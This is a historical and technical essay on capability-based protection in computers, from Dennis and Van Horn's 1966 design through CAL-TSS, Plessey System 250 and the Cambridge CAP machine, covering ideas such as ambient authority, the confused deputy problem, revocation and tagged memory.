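# The rise and marginalization of capability machines and operating systems

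## What a capability is, and what ordinary systems do instead

A capability is an unforgeable reference that names one object, such as a file, a block of memory or a printer, and specifies what its holder may do with that object. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a widely used survey from 1975, define it as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its bearer's right to the object. A program can use a file only if it holds a capability for that file, and only in the ways the capability allows. A capability machine is a computer whose processor recognises and protects such references. A capability operating system protects them in software, on either special hardware or an ordinary processor. Engineers have built both kinds since Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT set out the idea in 1966.

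The operating systems on most desktop computers and servers, including Windows and Linux, instead base a program's access on the user who runs it. The program can normally do whatever that user can do. This is called ambient authority, because the program doesn't have to present a specific reference or permission to use its access. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives the example of `open()`, which a program on the Unix operating system calls to request the use of a file. The program supplies a file name and no credentials. The kernel, the part of the operating system with full control of the hardware, checks the user's account and grants or refuses the request.

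The principle of least authority holds that a program should have only the access its task needs. Ordinary systems give even trivial programs more than that. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) gives the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs only to draw in its own window, receive clicks and keystrokes, and perhaps save a game to one file. On the systems the paper describes, it could also search the player's e-mail and sell the contents without exploiting a bug or breaking a rule.

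### Two ways to copy a file

Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that produce the same result:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

With the first command, the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) starts the copying program `cp` and passes it two file names as text. `cp` then calls the kernel to open the files with those names. Because the user might type the name of any file, `cp` must be able to open every file that the user can open. Its least authority is therefore the user's entire authority over the file system. An administrator could not reduce that authority without breaking the command, because `cp` receives only the files' names.

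With the second command, the shell opens both files before `cat` starts. The kernel records the open files in a table that it keeps for each running program, and `cat` refers to them by their positions in the table, which are called file descriptors. `cat` reads from one, writes to the other, and never handles a file name. Unix still runs `cat` with all the user's authority, so the command is no safer than `cp`. Unlike `cp`, though, `cat` could still make the copy if it had no authority beyond the two file descriptors.

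Miller and colleagues call file descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities. One difference they identify is that access control lists govern the channels programs use to send descriptors to each other. Ordinary systems thus already contain both access control lists and something close to capabilities, although Miller and Shapiro remark that the systems' makers describe only the lists as access control.

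### The access matrix

The usual picture of who can reach what comes from Lampson (1971), in *Protection*. It is a table with a column for each object and a row for each protection domain, meaning the set of objects that a running piece of code can reach at a given moment. Here is a small one for two programs on a shared computer, with each program as one domain:

| | Statistics file | Billing file | Customer's output file |
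|---|---|---|---|
| **Compiler** | write | none | write |
| **Billing program** | read | read, write | none |

Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so storing the whole table wastes space. Cutting it into columns gives each object an access control list, which stays with the object and records which users may do what to it. The statistics file's list would read "compiler: write; billing program: read". Cutting the table into rows gives each program a C-list, a protected list of the capabilities it holds. The program refers to each capability by its position in the list. The compiler's C-list would have the statistics file (write) at position 0 and the output file (write) at position 1.

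The example makes access control lists look more precise than they usually are, because it lists programs, while real lists nearly always name users. Miller and colleagues trace this to the direction of the references, because a list attached to an object has to identify everything that may use the object, and running programs start and stop too quickly for anyone to keep such a list current. User accounts change slowly enough to list, but if the same user runs the compiler and the billing program, their two rows merge and each program gets the access of both.

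At any one moment, columns and rows can record the same facts, and researchers long disputed whether that makes the two approaches equivalent. They differ in how a program refers to an object. Levy (1984) points out in *Capability- and Object-Based System Concepts* that under access control lists, a program can try any name in the system, and the system then checks whether access is allowed. With C-lists, a program can refer only to objects for which it holds a capability.

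### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for joining the reference to the permission is an anecdote. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy had a stake in the argument, since he was by then senior architect at Key Logic, the firm behind a capability operating system, but anyone can reproduce the mechanism he describes.

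Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's staff had also altered the compiler to gather statistics on which features of the language people used, and it wrote these to a file called STAT in SYSX. Customers had no right to write there, so the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. That directory also held BILL, the company's billing records. Then this happened:

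1. A customer ran the compiler and gave the name of BILL, in SYSX, as the destination for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed that name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the file. The license covered everything in SYSX, so the answer was yes.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records, which were lost.

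Every part worked as specified. The compiler was a deputy for both the customer and Tymshare, with some authority from each. Its request contained a file name but did not indicate whose authority should apply. The license was meant for STAT, but it also covered a file that the customer had chosen.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could reject output files outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject names in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the code was written, and someone with proper access to the directory might make a legitimate request. A special check for BILL would leave other sensitive files, such as STAT, exposed. Tymshare did add a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing between its own license and the customer's authority before opening a file. This worked for the compiler,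 but some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the system had other kinds of authority besides access to files. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions under which a program could open a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

In a capability system, Tymshare installs the compiler with a capability to write STAT, say at position 0 of its C-list. A customer who wants debugging output passes a capability for the output file, which goes into position 1. The compiler writes statistics through position 0 and debugging output through position 1, without using file names. A customer without a capability for BILL has nothing to pass, and typing the file's name has no effect. If the customer does have one and passes it, the compiler overwrites BILL on the customer's authority, as it should. The same capability identifies the file and authorises the writing, so the choice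 of file and the authority to write to it cannot come from different people.

A careless programmer can still get this wrong, for example by having the compiler write debugging output through position 0. Miller and colleagues also warn that a program is open to the old confusion if it tries each of its permissions in turn until one works. They claim only that capabilities let a programmer keep each permission tied to its purpose. The compiler's author could not do this under ambient authority.

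### Handing access on and taking it back

Passing a capability to a program enlarges its protection domain by one object. Most capability systems apply the same idea inside programs. On a conventional machine, every routine a program calls can reach everything the program can. A protected procedure is a routine that runs in its own protection domain, with its own C-list, so it and its caller are shielded from each other. The caller passes capabilities for whatever the routine needs, and the routine cannot reach the caller's other objects.

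Levy describes a shared-calendar service that creates a calendar for a user and returns a capability as proof of ownership. If that capability allowed direct reading and writing of memory, the user could corrupt the service's records, and anyone the user lent it to could read private entries. The service therefore returns a restricted capability, which identifies the calendar but gives no access to its contents. When the user presents it with a request, the service's code must obtain the fuller access that the user lacks. It does this through rights amplification, in which the code that manages a type of object gains more access to such an object than its caller has.

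Revocation, taking back access already handed out, is harder with capabilities than with lists. Levy compares the two using a safe-deposit box. If the bank keeps a list of authorised people, the owner can have a name struck off, but if it issues keys, a friend may have copied one before giving it back. In *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, the second part of their survey, Saltzer and Schroeder add that an owner cannot easily find out who holds access, because copies of a capability may be anywhere in the system. The standard remedy, which dates from 1974, is to hand out a capability for an intermediary object that forwards requests to the real one. Each use then takes an extra step, but the owner can later tell the intermediary to stop, which immediately removes access for everyone who received it that way.

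The comparison with keys is misleading about confinement, which means ensuring that a program cannot pass on the information or access it was given. A person can hand a key to anybody, but in most capability systems, Miller and colleagues note, a program can pass a capability only to a recipient it already has a capability to reach. One can therefore confine a group of programs by giving them no capability to reach anything outside the group. This blocks the official channels, but covert ones, such as signalling through the timing of operations, need separate measures.

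### Making capabilities unforgeable

None of this holds if a program can forge a capability by writing the right bits into memory. The early solutions grew out of segmented memory. A segment is a block of memory addressed and protected as one unit, and a descriptor is a protected word holding the segment's location and length. On each access, the hardware checks the requested position against the length and blocks any access past the end. Only the operating system can load descriptors on a conventional segmented machine, whereas any program on a capability machine can load a genuine capability into a register, a small store inside the processor. Designers have had two main ways to guarantee that a capability is genuine.

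The first is to keep capabilities apart from data, in C-lists. The system marks each segment as holding one or the other, and ordinary instructions cannot write into a capability segment. The hardware for this can be as little as one bit per segment. Instructions also stay compact, because a position in a C-list is a short number. Separation makes data structures more complicated, however, because most objects contain both data and references to other objects. Fabry (1974) observed in *Capability-Based Addressing* that each such object then needs two segments, extra capabilities to pair the segments, and possibly extra disk accesses to move them in and out of memory.

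The second way is tagged memory, which has extra hidden bits that mark which words are genuine capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the simplest version, with one tag bit for every word:

- The instruction that loads a capability register works only on a word whose tag is on.
- The instruction that stores a capability register in memory turns the tag on.
- Every other store instruction turns the tag off.

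A program can copy a capability anywhere, including next to ordinary data. If it changes even one bit of the capability with ordinary instructions, the hardware clears the tag and the word becomes just a number.

Tags take up memory and complicate the hardware. IBM's System/38 had one tag bit per 32-bit word, an overhead of about 3 percent. Its capabilities filled four words, and Levy's *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* explains a further problem this created. When two capabilities were adjacent, the last half of one and the first half of the next made four tagged words in a row that were not a valid capability. IBM avoided this by requiring every capability to begin at a multiple of 16 bytes. The machine also had to save the tags whenever it wrote a segment to disk and restore them when it read the segment back.

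Fabry expected tags to win in the long run, because the advantages of separating capabilities from data were "all technological" and some of the drawbacks were intrinsic. Ten years later Levy found that C-lists had dominated so far, and credited compilers, which could hide the separation from the programmer. Some designs, such as Intel's iAPX 432, compromised by dividing a single segment into a data part and a capability part.

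### The systems in order

The dates up to 1981, apart from the one for KeyKOS, are those Levy gives for each system's design or introduction.

- **1961:** Burroughs B5000, a commercial computer with descriptors
- **1966:** Dennis and Van Horn's design for a capability operating system
- **1967:** Chicago Magic Number Machine, the first design for capability hardware
- **1969:** Plessey System 250, the first industrial capability computer
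- **1970:** Cambridge CAP, a university machine
- **1971:** Hydra, a capability operating system at Carnegie Mellon University
- **1975:** the start of the Tymshare project that became KeyKOS
- **1978:** IBM System/38, the first major commercial capability system
- **1981:** Intel iAPX 432, a microprocessor system
- **1999:** the main paper on EROS, the successor to KeyKOS
- **2010:** Capsicum, which added capabilities to Unix, and the start of CHERI, which adds them to modern processors

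## The first designs, 1961 to 1971

Capabilities came out of time-sharing. At first, a programmer booked a room-sized computer for a block of time, and the machine sat idle while its user thought or mounted tapes. Operators then began running programs in batches, which kept the machine busy but left users waiting for a printout. Time-sharing gave each user a terminal and divided the computer's time among them. In *CAL Timesharing System*, McJones (2023), a programmer who worked on one of the early systems, names projects at MIT, Dartmouth and Berkeley as the pioneers.

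A time-shared computer holds many people's programs and data at once, so a mistake in one program can destroy another user's work. Separating users completely would prevent this, but they also wanted common libraries, shared data and programs that served many people. The system therefore had to allow some kinds of access between users and block the rest.

The Burroughs B5000 of 1961 gave each program a table of descriptors, called the program reference table, through which the program referred to its segments. Dennis and Van Horn credited this table as the source of their C-list. Levy, in *Early Capability Architectures*, adds that capabilities went further than descriptors because they could refer to objects other than memory, last as long as those objects did, and let users add their own protected services to the system.

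### Dennis and Van Horn's supervisor

Dennis and Van Horn (1965) set out a design on paper in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, published first as an MIT report and then in a journal in March 1966. They defined a set of "meta-instructions", requests that a program makes to the supervisor, which is the system's core hardware and software. They left open how the supervisor would carry them out.

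Every computation has one C-list, which defines its protection domain (they called it a "sphere of protection"). Besides its pointer to an object and its statement of the permitted uses, each capability has an ownership bit. For segments, there are five access indicators:

| Indicator | What the holder may do |
|---|---|
| X | run the segment as code, which may read constants stored within it |
| R | read it as data |
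| XR | run it and read it |
| RW | read and write it |
| XRW | run, read and write it |

A program refers to a word in memory by two numbers, the segment's position in the C-list and the word's position in the segment. For example, `[2, 40]` is word 40 of the segment at position 2. The C-list also holds capabilities for input and output devices, directories and other protection domains. Dennis and Van Horn suggested that a capability point to its object by a unique code, assigned when the system creates the object, rather than by a hardware address. The supervisor could then move the object without invalidating references to it.

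The ownership bit distinguishes an owner from a borrower. An owner can give other computations access to an object and can delete it, which makes all remaining capabilities for it useless. No meta-instruction lets an owner withdraw one borrower's capability without deleting the object, unless the borrower is a domain that the owner's program created.

Dennis and Van Horn called such a domain an inferior sphere. It starts with an empty C-list, and its creator copies capabilities into it with `grant`, which can reduce the access they allow but never increase it. Its main purpose is debugging. A programming system can test a faulty program in an inferior sphere with X access to the program's code and RW access to one scratch segment, so the program can't reach the user's other files. If the program tries to use a capability it lacks or runs past the end of a segment, the supervisor suspends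 it and starts a process in the creator's domain. The creator receives a code for the type of error and a capability for the suspended process. With that capability, it can inspect and change the program's registers and let the program continue.

Directories let people find objects by name. Each item in a directory pairs a name with a capability and is marked either private or free. `acquire` copies a capability from a directory into the C-list, and `place` puts one from the C-list into a directory. There is no separate kind of object for files. A segment survives as long as some C-list or directory contains a capability for it, even if its owner has dropped it.

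Any program can get a borrower's capability for any user's root directory and acquire the items marked free. Levy points out that this mark alone cannot give access to one user and deny it to another. To do that, the lender writes a procedure that calls the supervisor to find out which user owns the borrowing process, and then transmits the capability or refuses. The procedure does not check the user's identity again each time the borrower uses the capability.

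The design restricted ordinary programs less. Whenever the supervisor started a computation for a user, it put an owner's capability for the user's root directory in the computation's C-list. The computation could then acquire everything the user owned, much as it could under ambient authority. Programmers could get closer to least authority with inferior spheres and protected procedures, but these were optional.

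### A call between two users

The `enter` meta-instruction calls a protected procedure. Suppose Ben keeps a table of rainfall records and has written a procedure that checks new readings and adds them. A weather station lets Ann read a month of its readings, and she wants Ben's procedure to add them to the table. Ben does not want Ann's programs to write to his table directly, and Ann does not want his procedure to reach her other files.

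Ben uses `create entry` to make an entry capability, which permits calls to the procedure at a starting point he has chosen and contains a pointer to his C-list. He places it in his directory and marks it free, and Ann acquires it. Her program then executes `enter 3, 0, 2`, which uses the entry capability at position 3, begins at its starting point 0, and passes the capability at position 2.

1. The supervisor suspends Ann's process.
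2. It creates a new process that uses Ben's C-list, and adds two capabilities to that list. One is for Ann's suspended process, and the other is a copy of her capability for the readings.
3. The new process begins at the starting point, with the positions of the two added capabilities in its registers.
4. Ben's procedure reads the readings through position 4 and updates the table through position 1. It can return a result by changing the saved registers of Ann's process.
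5. The procedure executes `continue 3`, which restarts Ann's process and deletes the capability for it from Ben's C-list.

| | Ann's C-list | Ben's C-list |
|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 0: her root directory (owned)<br>1: her program (X)<br>2: station's readings (R)<br>3: entry to Ben's procedure | 0: his procedure (X, owned)<br>1: rainfall table (RW, owned)<br>2: entry to his procedure (owned) |
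| **During** | the same, with her process suspended | the same, plus<br>3: Ann's suspended process<br>4: station's readings (R) |
| **After** | the same, with her process running | 0 to 2 as before<br>4: station's readings (R), until his procedure releases it |

Ann's process never holds a capability for the rainfall table, and it cannot jump past the checks into the middle of Ben's procedure. Ben's procedure can reach only one of the objects in Ann's C-list.

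The protection has two weak points. `continue` does not remove the copied capability for the readings, so Ben's domain keeps it until his code gives it up. Ben's procedure can also alter Ann's saved registers. Dennis and Van Horn required the supervisor to refuse changes to "certain critical parts" of that saved state, such as the choice of C-list, but did not list all of those parts.

### First attempts at MIT and Chicago

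MIT built the first system with these operations, from Dennis's design, on a modified PDP-1, an early minicomputer. The machine had 12K words of memory and served five typewriter terminals. The operating system kept each process's C-list in a part of the process's memory that the program could neither read nor change. It used capabilities only for fairly large resources, such as files, directories, queues and devices, not for each memory access.

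The PDP-1 system also made protected procedures more useful. A service could issue many entry capabilities for itself, each containing a different number that the holder could not alter. A shared-calendar service like Levy's could put the number 5 in one user's capability and 6 in another's, then use the number to find the right calendar. The number had six bits, so a service could distinguish only 64 objects, but this was enough for a small group. Students used the system until the mid-1970s.

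The University of Chicago's Institute for Computer Research began a much more ambitious project in 1967. Its Magic Number Machine was the first attempt to build capabilities into hardware. The machine was meant to provide a general computing service, support research and connect new peripheral devices. It had sixteen data registers and six capability registers. Before using a segment, a program had to load a capability for it into a capability register. Each instruction that accessed memory then named that register and a position within the segment. Besides making the usual check against the segment's length, the hardware checked that the capability allowed this kind of access and that the segment was in main memory. Once the capability was loaded, ordinary accesses needed no help from the supervisor.

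The designers departed from Dennis and Van Horn's plan in two ways. They put the segment's hardware address inside the capability, so moving a segment meant finding and changing every capability for it. They also made protected procedures faster by leaving the caller unprotected. A procedure ran with all of its caller's capabilities as well as its own private ones. On this machine, Ann still couldn't have touched Ben's table, but Ben's procedure could have reached all of Ann's objects.

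The Chicago group ran out of money before it finished the machine, so no one could measure how much overhead its checks would add in daily use. Its capability registers still became a model for later designs, including the Plessey System 250.

### CAL-TSS: a capability system for a whole campus

By 1966 the University of California at Berkeley wanted one large computer for both batch work and time-sharing. No large commercial machine came with a time-sharing system, so the university's Computer Center decided to write its own. Design of the CAL Timesharing System, or CAL-TSS, began in June 1968 on a Control Data 6400. Lampson and Sturgis, who were the system's principal architects and so were judging their own work, give the fullest account of it in *Reflections on an Operating System Design* (1976).

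The designers wanted to serve about 200 people at once and to run existing programs for Scope, Control Data's batch system, unchanged. The 6400 was poorly suited to this because it had only 32K words of main memory, and its simple memory protection confined each program to one continuous block. A further 300K words of extended core storage (ECS) could exchange data with main memory very quickly, but programs could not run there.

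The kernel managed eight types of objects, including files, processes and C-lists, and kept them all in ECS. A capability held the object's type, the holder's rights and two numbers: the object's unique name and its position in a "master object table". The table entry held the object's current address and the same unique name, and the kernel compared the two names whenever a program used the capability. To move an object, the kernel changed one address in the table. After it deleted an object, the names no longer matched, so old capabilities for the object stopped working. The Berkeley team thus solved Chicago's problem with moving segments by following Dennis and Van Horn's advice.

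A program also needed a capability for each operation it performed, and it referred to the operation by the capability's position in its C-list. *An Overview of the CAL Time-Sharing System* (Lampson, 1969), written while the team was building the kernel, explains that putting a different operation in position 3 would redirect every call the program made to "operation 3". A user could therefore run a program in an "envelope" that intercepted its requests to the outside world.

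Above the kernel, a second layer handled the disk and named directories. The kernel successfully protected itself against errors in this layer. The team recorded 18 crashes in the last three months of operation. Fourteen came from software above the kernel and left the kernel intact, three probably came from the hardware, and one had no known cause. The team also wrote a Scope simulator with about three person-months of work. It ran many existing programs unchanged, although they did not use the new system's features.

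### Why CAL-TSS ended

The system ran its first public demonstration, with two terminals, in July 1969. The permanent file system and command processor were not ready until April 1971. Records in the Computer History Museum's *CAL TSS Archive* (2025) document the project's difficulties. Jim Gray resigned as the project's director in June 1970, calling the job "thankless, draining, mundane, and unpleasant". According to a March 1971 memo, the computer center's money troubles could end the project. In late October the team began charging for use, at $130 per hour of processor time, and about five weeks later it announced that the Chancellor's office had decided to discontinue the system.

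Participants disagree about how well the system worked. McJones (2023), in *CAL Timesharing System (1968-1971)*, says that funding ran out just as the system reached full functionality, and that it served dozens of users before it shut down in May 1972. Lampson and Sturgis say that it was still neither efficient nor usable enough for the computer center to put into service. The capacity figures support Lampson and Sturgis. The finished system could support about 15 simultaneous users, while the target in its manual, UC Berkeley Computer Center's *The CAL Time-Sharing System* (1971), was up to 256.

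Lampson and Sturgis give three reasons for the failure. The first was that the design contained many untested ideas. Experience with other large systems suggested that a team had to build many parts two or three times before they ran fast enough, and Berkeley had no time for that. About a dozen people worked on CAL-TSS over its life. Lampson and Sturgis put the total effort at 20 person-years, while *A Postmortem for a Time Sharing System* (Sturgis, 1974) puts it at 30. Apart from one part-time adviser, nobody on the team had worked on an operating system before, and they had to write everything in machine language.

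Management was inexperienced too. The team often worked on whatever looked interesting, and sometimes continued even after the work exposed a serious flaw in the design. Sturgis (1971), in *CAL TSS Report*, put interactive languages for students and other "light" users first among the original goals. By then, three years into the project, he was telling management that his small staff could not pursue everything at once.

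The last reason was that the team had mistaken a kernel for an operating system and badly underestimated the work needed to make it usable by ordinary programmers. According to a document from about 1970 in the museum's archive, one of the most common questions at the terminals was about the message "34.64.95 BEAD ERROR! BEAD HERE!" The Bead was the interim command processor. In May 1971, Sturgis was still planning a version that would explain errors in words.

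None of these reasons concerns capabilities, and neither do the causes of some of the worst technical faults. The team tried to imitate memory-mapping hardware, which the 6400 lacked, by copying blocks between ECS and main memory. This forced the system to keep large amounts of data in ECS in case a program needed them. Because the designers also wanted to charge every cost to a particular user, the system removed data from ECS as soon as a program had finished with it, unless the program asked to keep it. As a result, the system fetched popular files and directories from disk over and over.

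Lampson and Sturgis judged capabilities "very successful" in CAL-TSS, but they also tied two serious problems to the way the system protected objects. Lampson later took a much less favourable view of capabilities.

One problem was speed. Every operation took at least 250 microseconds, although the hardware could exchange the processor's entire set of registers in about 2. When a program read a disk file at full speed, small kernel operations took up half its running time. Lampson and Sturgis thought that special treatment for the most common operations could have roughly halved the time they took. They considered the remaining time partly inherent in any system that switches protection domains in software, and saw hardware support as the only real solution. But a shortage of ECS space, not processor time, limited the system to 15 users, so faster operations alone would not have brought it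 near its target.

The other problem, storing capabilities on disk, contributed directly to that shortage. The kernel treated the disk as a device that held plain bits. The upper layer could write a description of a C-list to disk, but restoring the list would have required turning those bits back into capabilities. If the kernel had let the upper layer convert arbitrary bits this way, that layer could have forged a capability for anything.

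As a compromise, the team let files and directories move to disk while keeping C-lists, processes and most other kernel objects in ECS. They expected those objects to be few and to matter only while a user was logged in, but the objects filled a significant part of ECS, and some had to outlast a session. Capabilities for input and output devices, for example, had to be available again after every restart. Since directories could not hold these capabilities, the team invented "name tags", permanent stand-ins that the system matched to the real capabilities each time it started.

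By 1976, Lampson and Sturgis had worked out a repair. The kernel would divide objects into regions and let the upper layer make capabilities only for objects in its own region. The upper layer already had full control over those objects, so it would gain almost no new power. The upper layer could then rebuild a C-list from disk without being able to forge capabilities for the kernel's own objects or anything else outside its region. They expected the change to be easy, but Berkeley had shut CAL-TSS down four years earlier, so they never tried it there.

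## Two British machines that worked: Plessey System 250 and Cambridge CAP, 1970 to 1977

Lampson and Sturgis concluded from CAL-TSS that only hardware could make switching between protection domains efficient. By the time they published that view in 1976, two British groups had built such hardware. Both got the idea from the Chicago machine through Maurice Wilkes of the University of Cambridge, who visited Chicago in 1968 and 1969, as Wilkes and Needham (1979) recall in *The Cambridge CAP Computer and Its Operating System*. Levy's *The Plessey System 250* adds that Wilkes described capabilities in a textbook and sent a draft to Jack Cotton at Plessey, a British manufacturer of telecommunications equipment. Cotton added capabilities to a computer Plessey was already designing. In 1970, Wilkes and his colleague Roger Needham began work on the other machine, CAP, at Cambridge.

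### Containing faults in a telephone exchange

Plessey designed System 250 to control telephone exchanges. The target was an average of 50 years between failures, and engineers had to be able to repair and extend the system while it handled calls. A single processor could not meet those requirements, so the design allowed up to eight processors and eight memory modules. An installation normally had at least two of each. Any processor could run any program, so the others could take over when one failed.

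The processors could share work this way because they shared memory, but one faulty processor could then overwrite data that the others were using. In *Architectural Features of System 250* (1972), D. M. England, who managed the system's design, calls this the root problem of a multiprocessor. The designers used capabilities to limit the damage without restricting how programmers arranged their code and data. A program's capabilities were in the shared memory, so any processor could run the program, but while doing so it could reach only the segments those capabilities named.

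A program handling one telephone call might have a capability for a 40-word record of that call. If a bug or an electrical fault made the program compute position 45, the address would fail the length check and the processor would switch to a fault handler. Without the check, the program might overwrite another call's record, and the damage might not be discovered until much later. The same check protected equipment, because each device's control registers were addressed like a small block of memory. A program therefore operated a device with ordinary instructions and needed a capability to do so.

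Capabilities also made one kind of hardware fault more dangerous. Levy points out that a wrong bit in a capability could affect any program in the system, whereas a wrong bit in an address on a conventional machine is unlikely to harm anything outside the program that uses it. All the hardware that stores or carries capabilities therefore needs careful error checking, and System 250 kept a checksum with each segment's location and length.

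### Loading a capability

System 250 stored capabilities and data in separate segments. Each processor had eight data registers and eight capability registers, C0 to C7. C6 pointed to the running program's C-list, which Plessey called the Central Capability Block, and C7 pointed to the code. To use any other segment, the program first had to load a capability for that segment into a register, as on the Chicago machine.

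In memory, a capability was a single 24-bit word. Eight bits held the access rights, and the other 16 gave a position in the System Capability Table, which recorded each segment's location and length. The six possible rights were to read data, write data, run code, read capabilities, write capabilities, and enter a protected procedure.

Suppose that position 5 of the C-list contains a capability to read the call record, and that the record has entry 312 in the table. The instruction that loads this capability into C1 works as follows:

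1. The processor checks that C6 permits reading capabilities and that position 5 lies within the C-list.
2. It reads the 24-bit capability, which contains the right to read data and the number 312.
3. It reads entry 312 of the table to get the segment's base (its starting address) and limit (its length).
4. It combines the base, the limit and the right in C1, which is 48 bits wide.
5. It saves the number 312 in a separate segment called the Process Dump Stack. If the program later copies the capability back to memory, the processor uses this number to rebuild the 24-bit form.

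To read word 10 of the record, the program then specifies C1 and position 10. The processor adds 10 to the base and checks the limit and the access right without going back to the table.

As in CAL-TSS, the central table made segments easy to move, although the operating system also had to update any capability register that held the old address. Two programs could share entry 312 with different rights, because each program's capability held that program's rights.

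### Calls without a privileged mode

System 250 had no privileged mode, which most processors use to run the operating system without the usual restrictions. Programs called the operating system like any other protected procedure, with the `CALL` instruction.

The caller presents an enter capability, the equivalent of Dennis and Van Horn's entry capability, and gives the position in the procedure's C-list of the code to run. `CALL` saves the caller's place in its own code, along with C6 and C7, on the dump stack. It then loads C6 with a capability to read the procedure's C-list and C7 with the capability for the chosen code. `RETURN` restores the old values. System 250 switched domains within the same process in one instruction, whereas Dennis and Van Horn's supervisor would have created a new process for every such call.

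`CALL` left registers C0 to C4 unchanged so that they could carry arguments and results. This was fast, but it weakened the protection. A procedure could use any capability the caller had left in those registers, even one it did not need, and it could expose its own private capabilities by leaving them there when it returned. To prevent this, programmers had to clear the registers themselves. The weakness mattered less to Plessey, which mainly wanted to contain faults, than it would have to a company running its customers' programs.

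The operating system was a collection of protected procedures for managing memory, processes, files and messages. When a program requested a new message queue, the system built a C-list containing the queue's data and the code that handled it, and returned an enter capability for that list. Users could add their own services in the same way.

System 250 had no mode in which code escaped the capability checks, but some of its code still had to be trusted. The operating system England described in 1972 included a virtual store, which moved segments between memory and disk without involving the user's program. The software that moved the segments also rewrote capabilities, so a mistake in it could have produced a capability for the wrong segment. Former Plessey staff have since described System 250 as a "pure" machine that had no central operating system or virtual memory and was immune to hacking.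 England's description conflicts with their claims about the operating system and virtual memory, and the uncleared registers make immunity from attack doubtful.

### Two forms of capability, and garbage collection

A 16-bit number can distinguish only 65,536 table entries, and segments on disk could accumulate for years, so the operating system had to reuse entries. This was dangerous because if the call record moved to disk and the system gave entry 312 to a new segment, any program that still had the old capability could use it to reach the new segment. Plessey's 24-bit capability had no room for the unique name that CAL-TSS used to catch such errors, so the system could reuse an entry only when no capability in memory contained its number.

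To free table entries sooner, the system stored capabilities on disk in a different form, with the segment's disk address in place of the table number. No two segments had the same disk address, so it served as a unique name. The operating system converted every capability in a C-list when it moved the list to disk, and converted them back, possibly with different table numbers, when the list returned to memory. Plessey's method solved the problem that had kept Berkeley's C-lists off the disk and forced the team there to invent name tags.

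The system still could not detect when the last capability containing the number 312 had left memory, because programs copied capabilities with ordinary instructions that kept no record. It relied on a garbage collector, a background program that searched the capabilities in memory and on disk. The collector freed any entry that no capability in memory used, and deleted any segment for which it found no capability in either place.

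A program could also delete a segment explicitly, which let the system reuse its disk space. Capabilities for the deleted segment might still exist on disk, so the system used sequence numbers for disk sectors to invalidate them. The garbage collector later removed these capabilities.

### Who used System 250

Levy describes System 250 as the first working computer with capability addressing and the first one that a manufacturer sold. Its buyers are harder to identify. In 1984 he wrote that British military communications still used it, but he didn't say which network. Later accounts name Ptarmigan, the British Army's mobile communications network.

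The link is plausible. The Science Museum Group's *Radio transmitter from Ptarmigan communications system, 1985-2010* dates Plessey's work on Ptarmigan from 1973. The abstract of *Digital technology in the PTARMIGAN switch*, from 1979, describes a computer-controlled switch for 500 channels but does not name the computer. The dates are harder to reconcile, because a minister was still explaining to Parliament in November 1985 what Ptarmigan "will provide" (Hansard, 1985). Levy may have meant early Ptarmigan equipment or some other system.

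It is also unclear why the line ended. England and Levy give no sales figures or measured failure rate to compare with the 50-year target, and Levy's account stops while the machine was still in service. He thinks it probably succeeded because it was simple, which its narrow purpose made possible. Plessey did not mean it to compete with general-purpose computers, so its disappearance is weak evidence that customers rejected capabilities.

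### CAP and its hidden registers

Cambridge, where researchers later developed CHERI, built CAP for research into general-purpose time-sharing. Needham and Walker (1977) write in *The Cambridge CAP Computer and its protection system* that the aim was to give each module of a program access to the data it needs and nothing else. Needham led the project, and David Wheeler designed the hardware. Robin Walker worked out the protection scheme in his doctoral thesis and wrote the microprogram, the low-level code that carries out the processor's instructions. The machine came into use in 1976 with its own file system and compilers, and people outside the research group used it too.

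Programmers on System 250 had to load capability registers explicitly, whereas CAP programmers wrote the capability's location into the address and the machine loaded it. Needham and Walker give the example `XADDS 4/3/26`, which adds a word from memory to a running total. Here 4/3 means the capability at position 3 of capability segment 4, and 26 is the word's position in the segment that this capability refers to. A program could use up to 16 capability segments at once, each with up to 256 capabilities, and these segments together served as its C-list.

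Hardware called the capability unit held recent translations in 64 registers that were invisible to programs. When a program used the address above, the unit searched for a translation of 4/3. If it found one, it checked that the access was allowed and went straight to memory. Otherwise the microprogram worked out the segment's location, length and access rights, and put them in a register for next time.

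### Translating an address up the process tree

Each CAP process had its own table, the Process Resource List, instead of sharing a central one like Plessey's. The list covered everything that any procedure in the process could use. Each entry referred to a capability belonging to the parent process, whose own list referred to its parent in turn. Only the Master Coordinator, the process at the top of the tree, had a list with real memory addresses.

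Here is how the microprogram might translate 4/3/26 for a process just below the Master Coordinator. The numbers are invented.

| Entry it reads | What the entry refers to | Starting word | Length | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program's capability 4/3 | entry 20 of the process's list | 100 | 50 | read |
| Entry 20 of the process's list | Master Coordinator's capability 5/7 | 0 | 400 | read, write |
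| Master Coordinator's capability 5/7 | entry 2 of its own list | 1,000 | 400 | read, write |
| Entry 2 of the Master Coordinator's list | main memory | 30,000 | 8,000 | read, write |

The starting positions add up to 31,100, so word 26 is at address 31,126. The program can only read it, because each entry can narrow the access the next one allows but cannot widen it. Levy notes in *The Cambridge CAP Computer* that the machine needed four extra memory references to reach one word, unless the capability unit already held the translation.

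CAP's designers wanted any process to be able to run others beneath it. A parent could write directly into its child's resource list, because the entries could only refer to things the parent could already reach. The parent therefore needed no special privilege, and CAP, like System 250, had no privileged mode. Wilkes and Needham give the example of a teacher who receives a share of the computer and divides it among students without involving the people who run the system.

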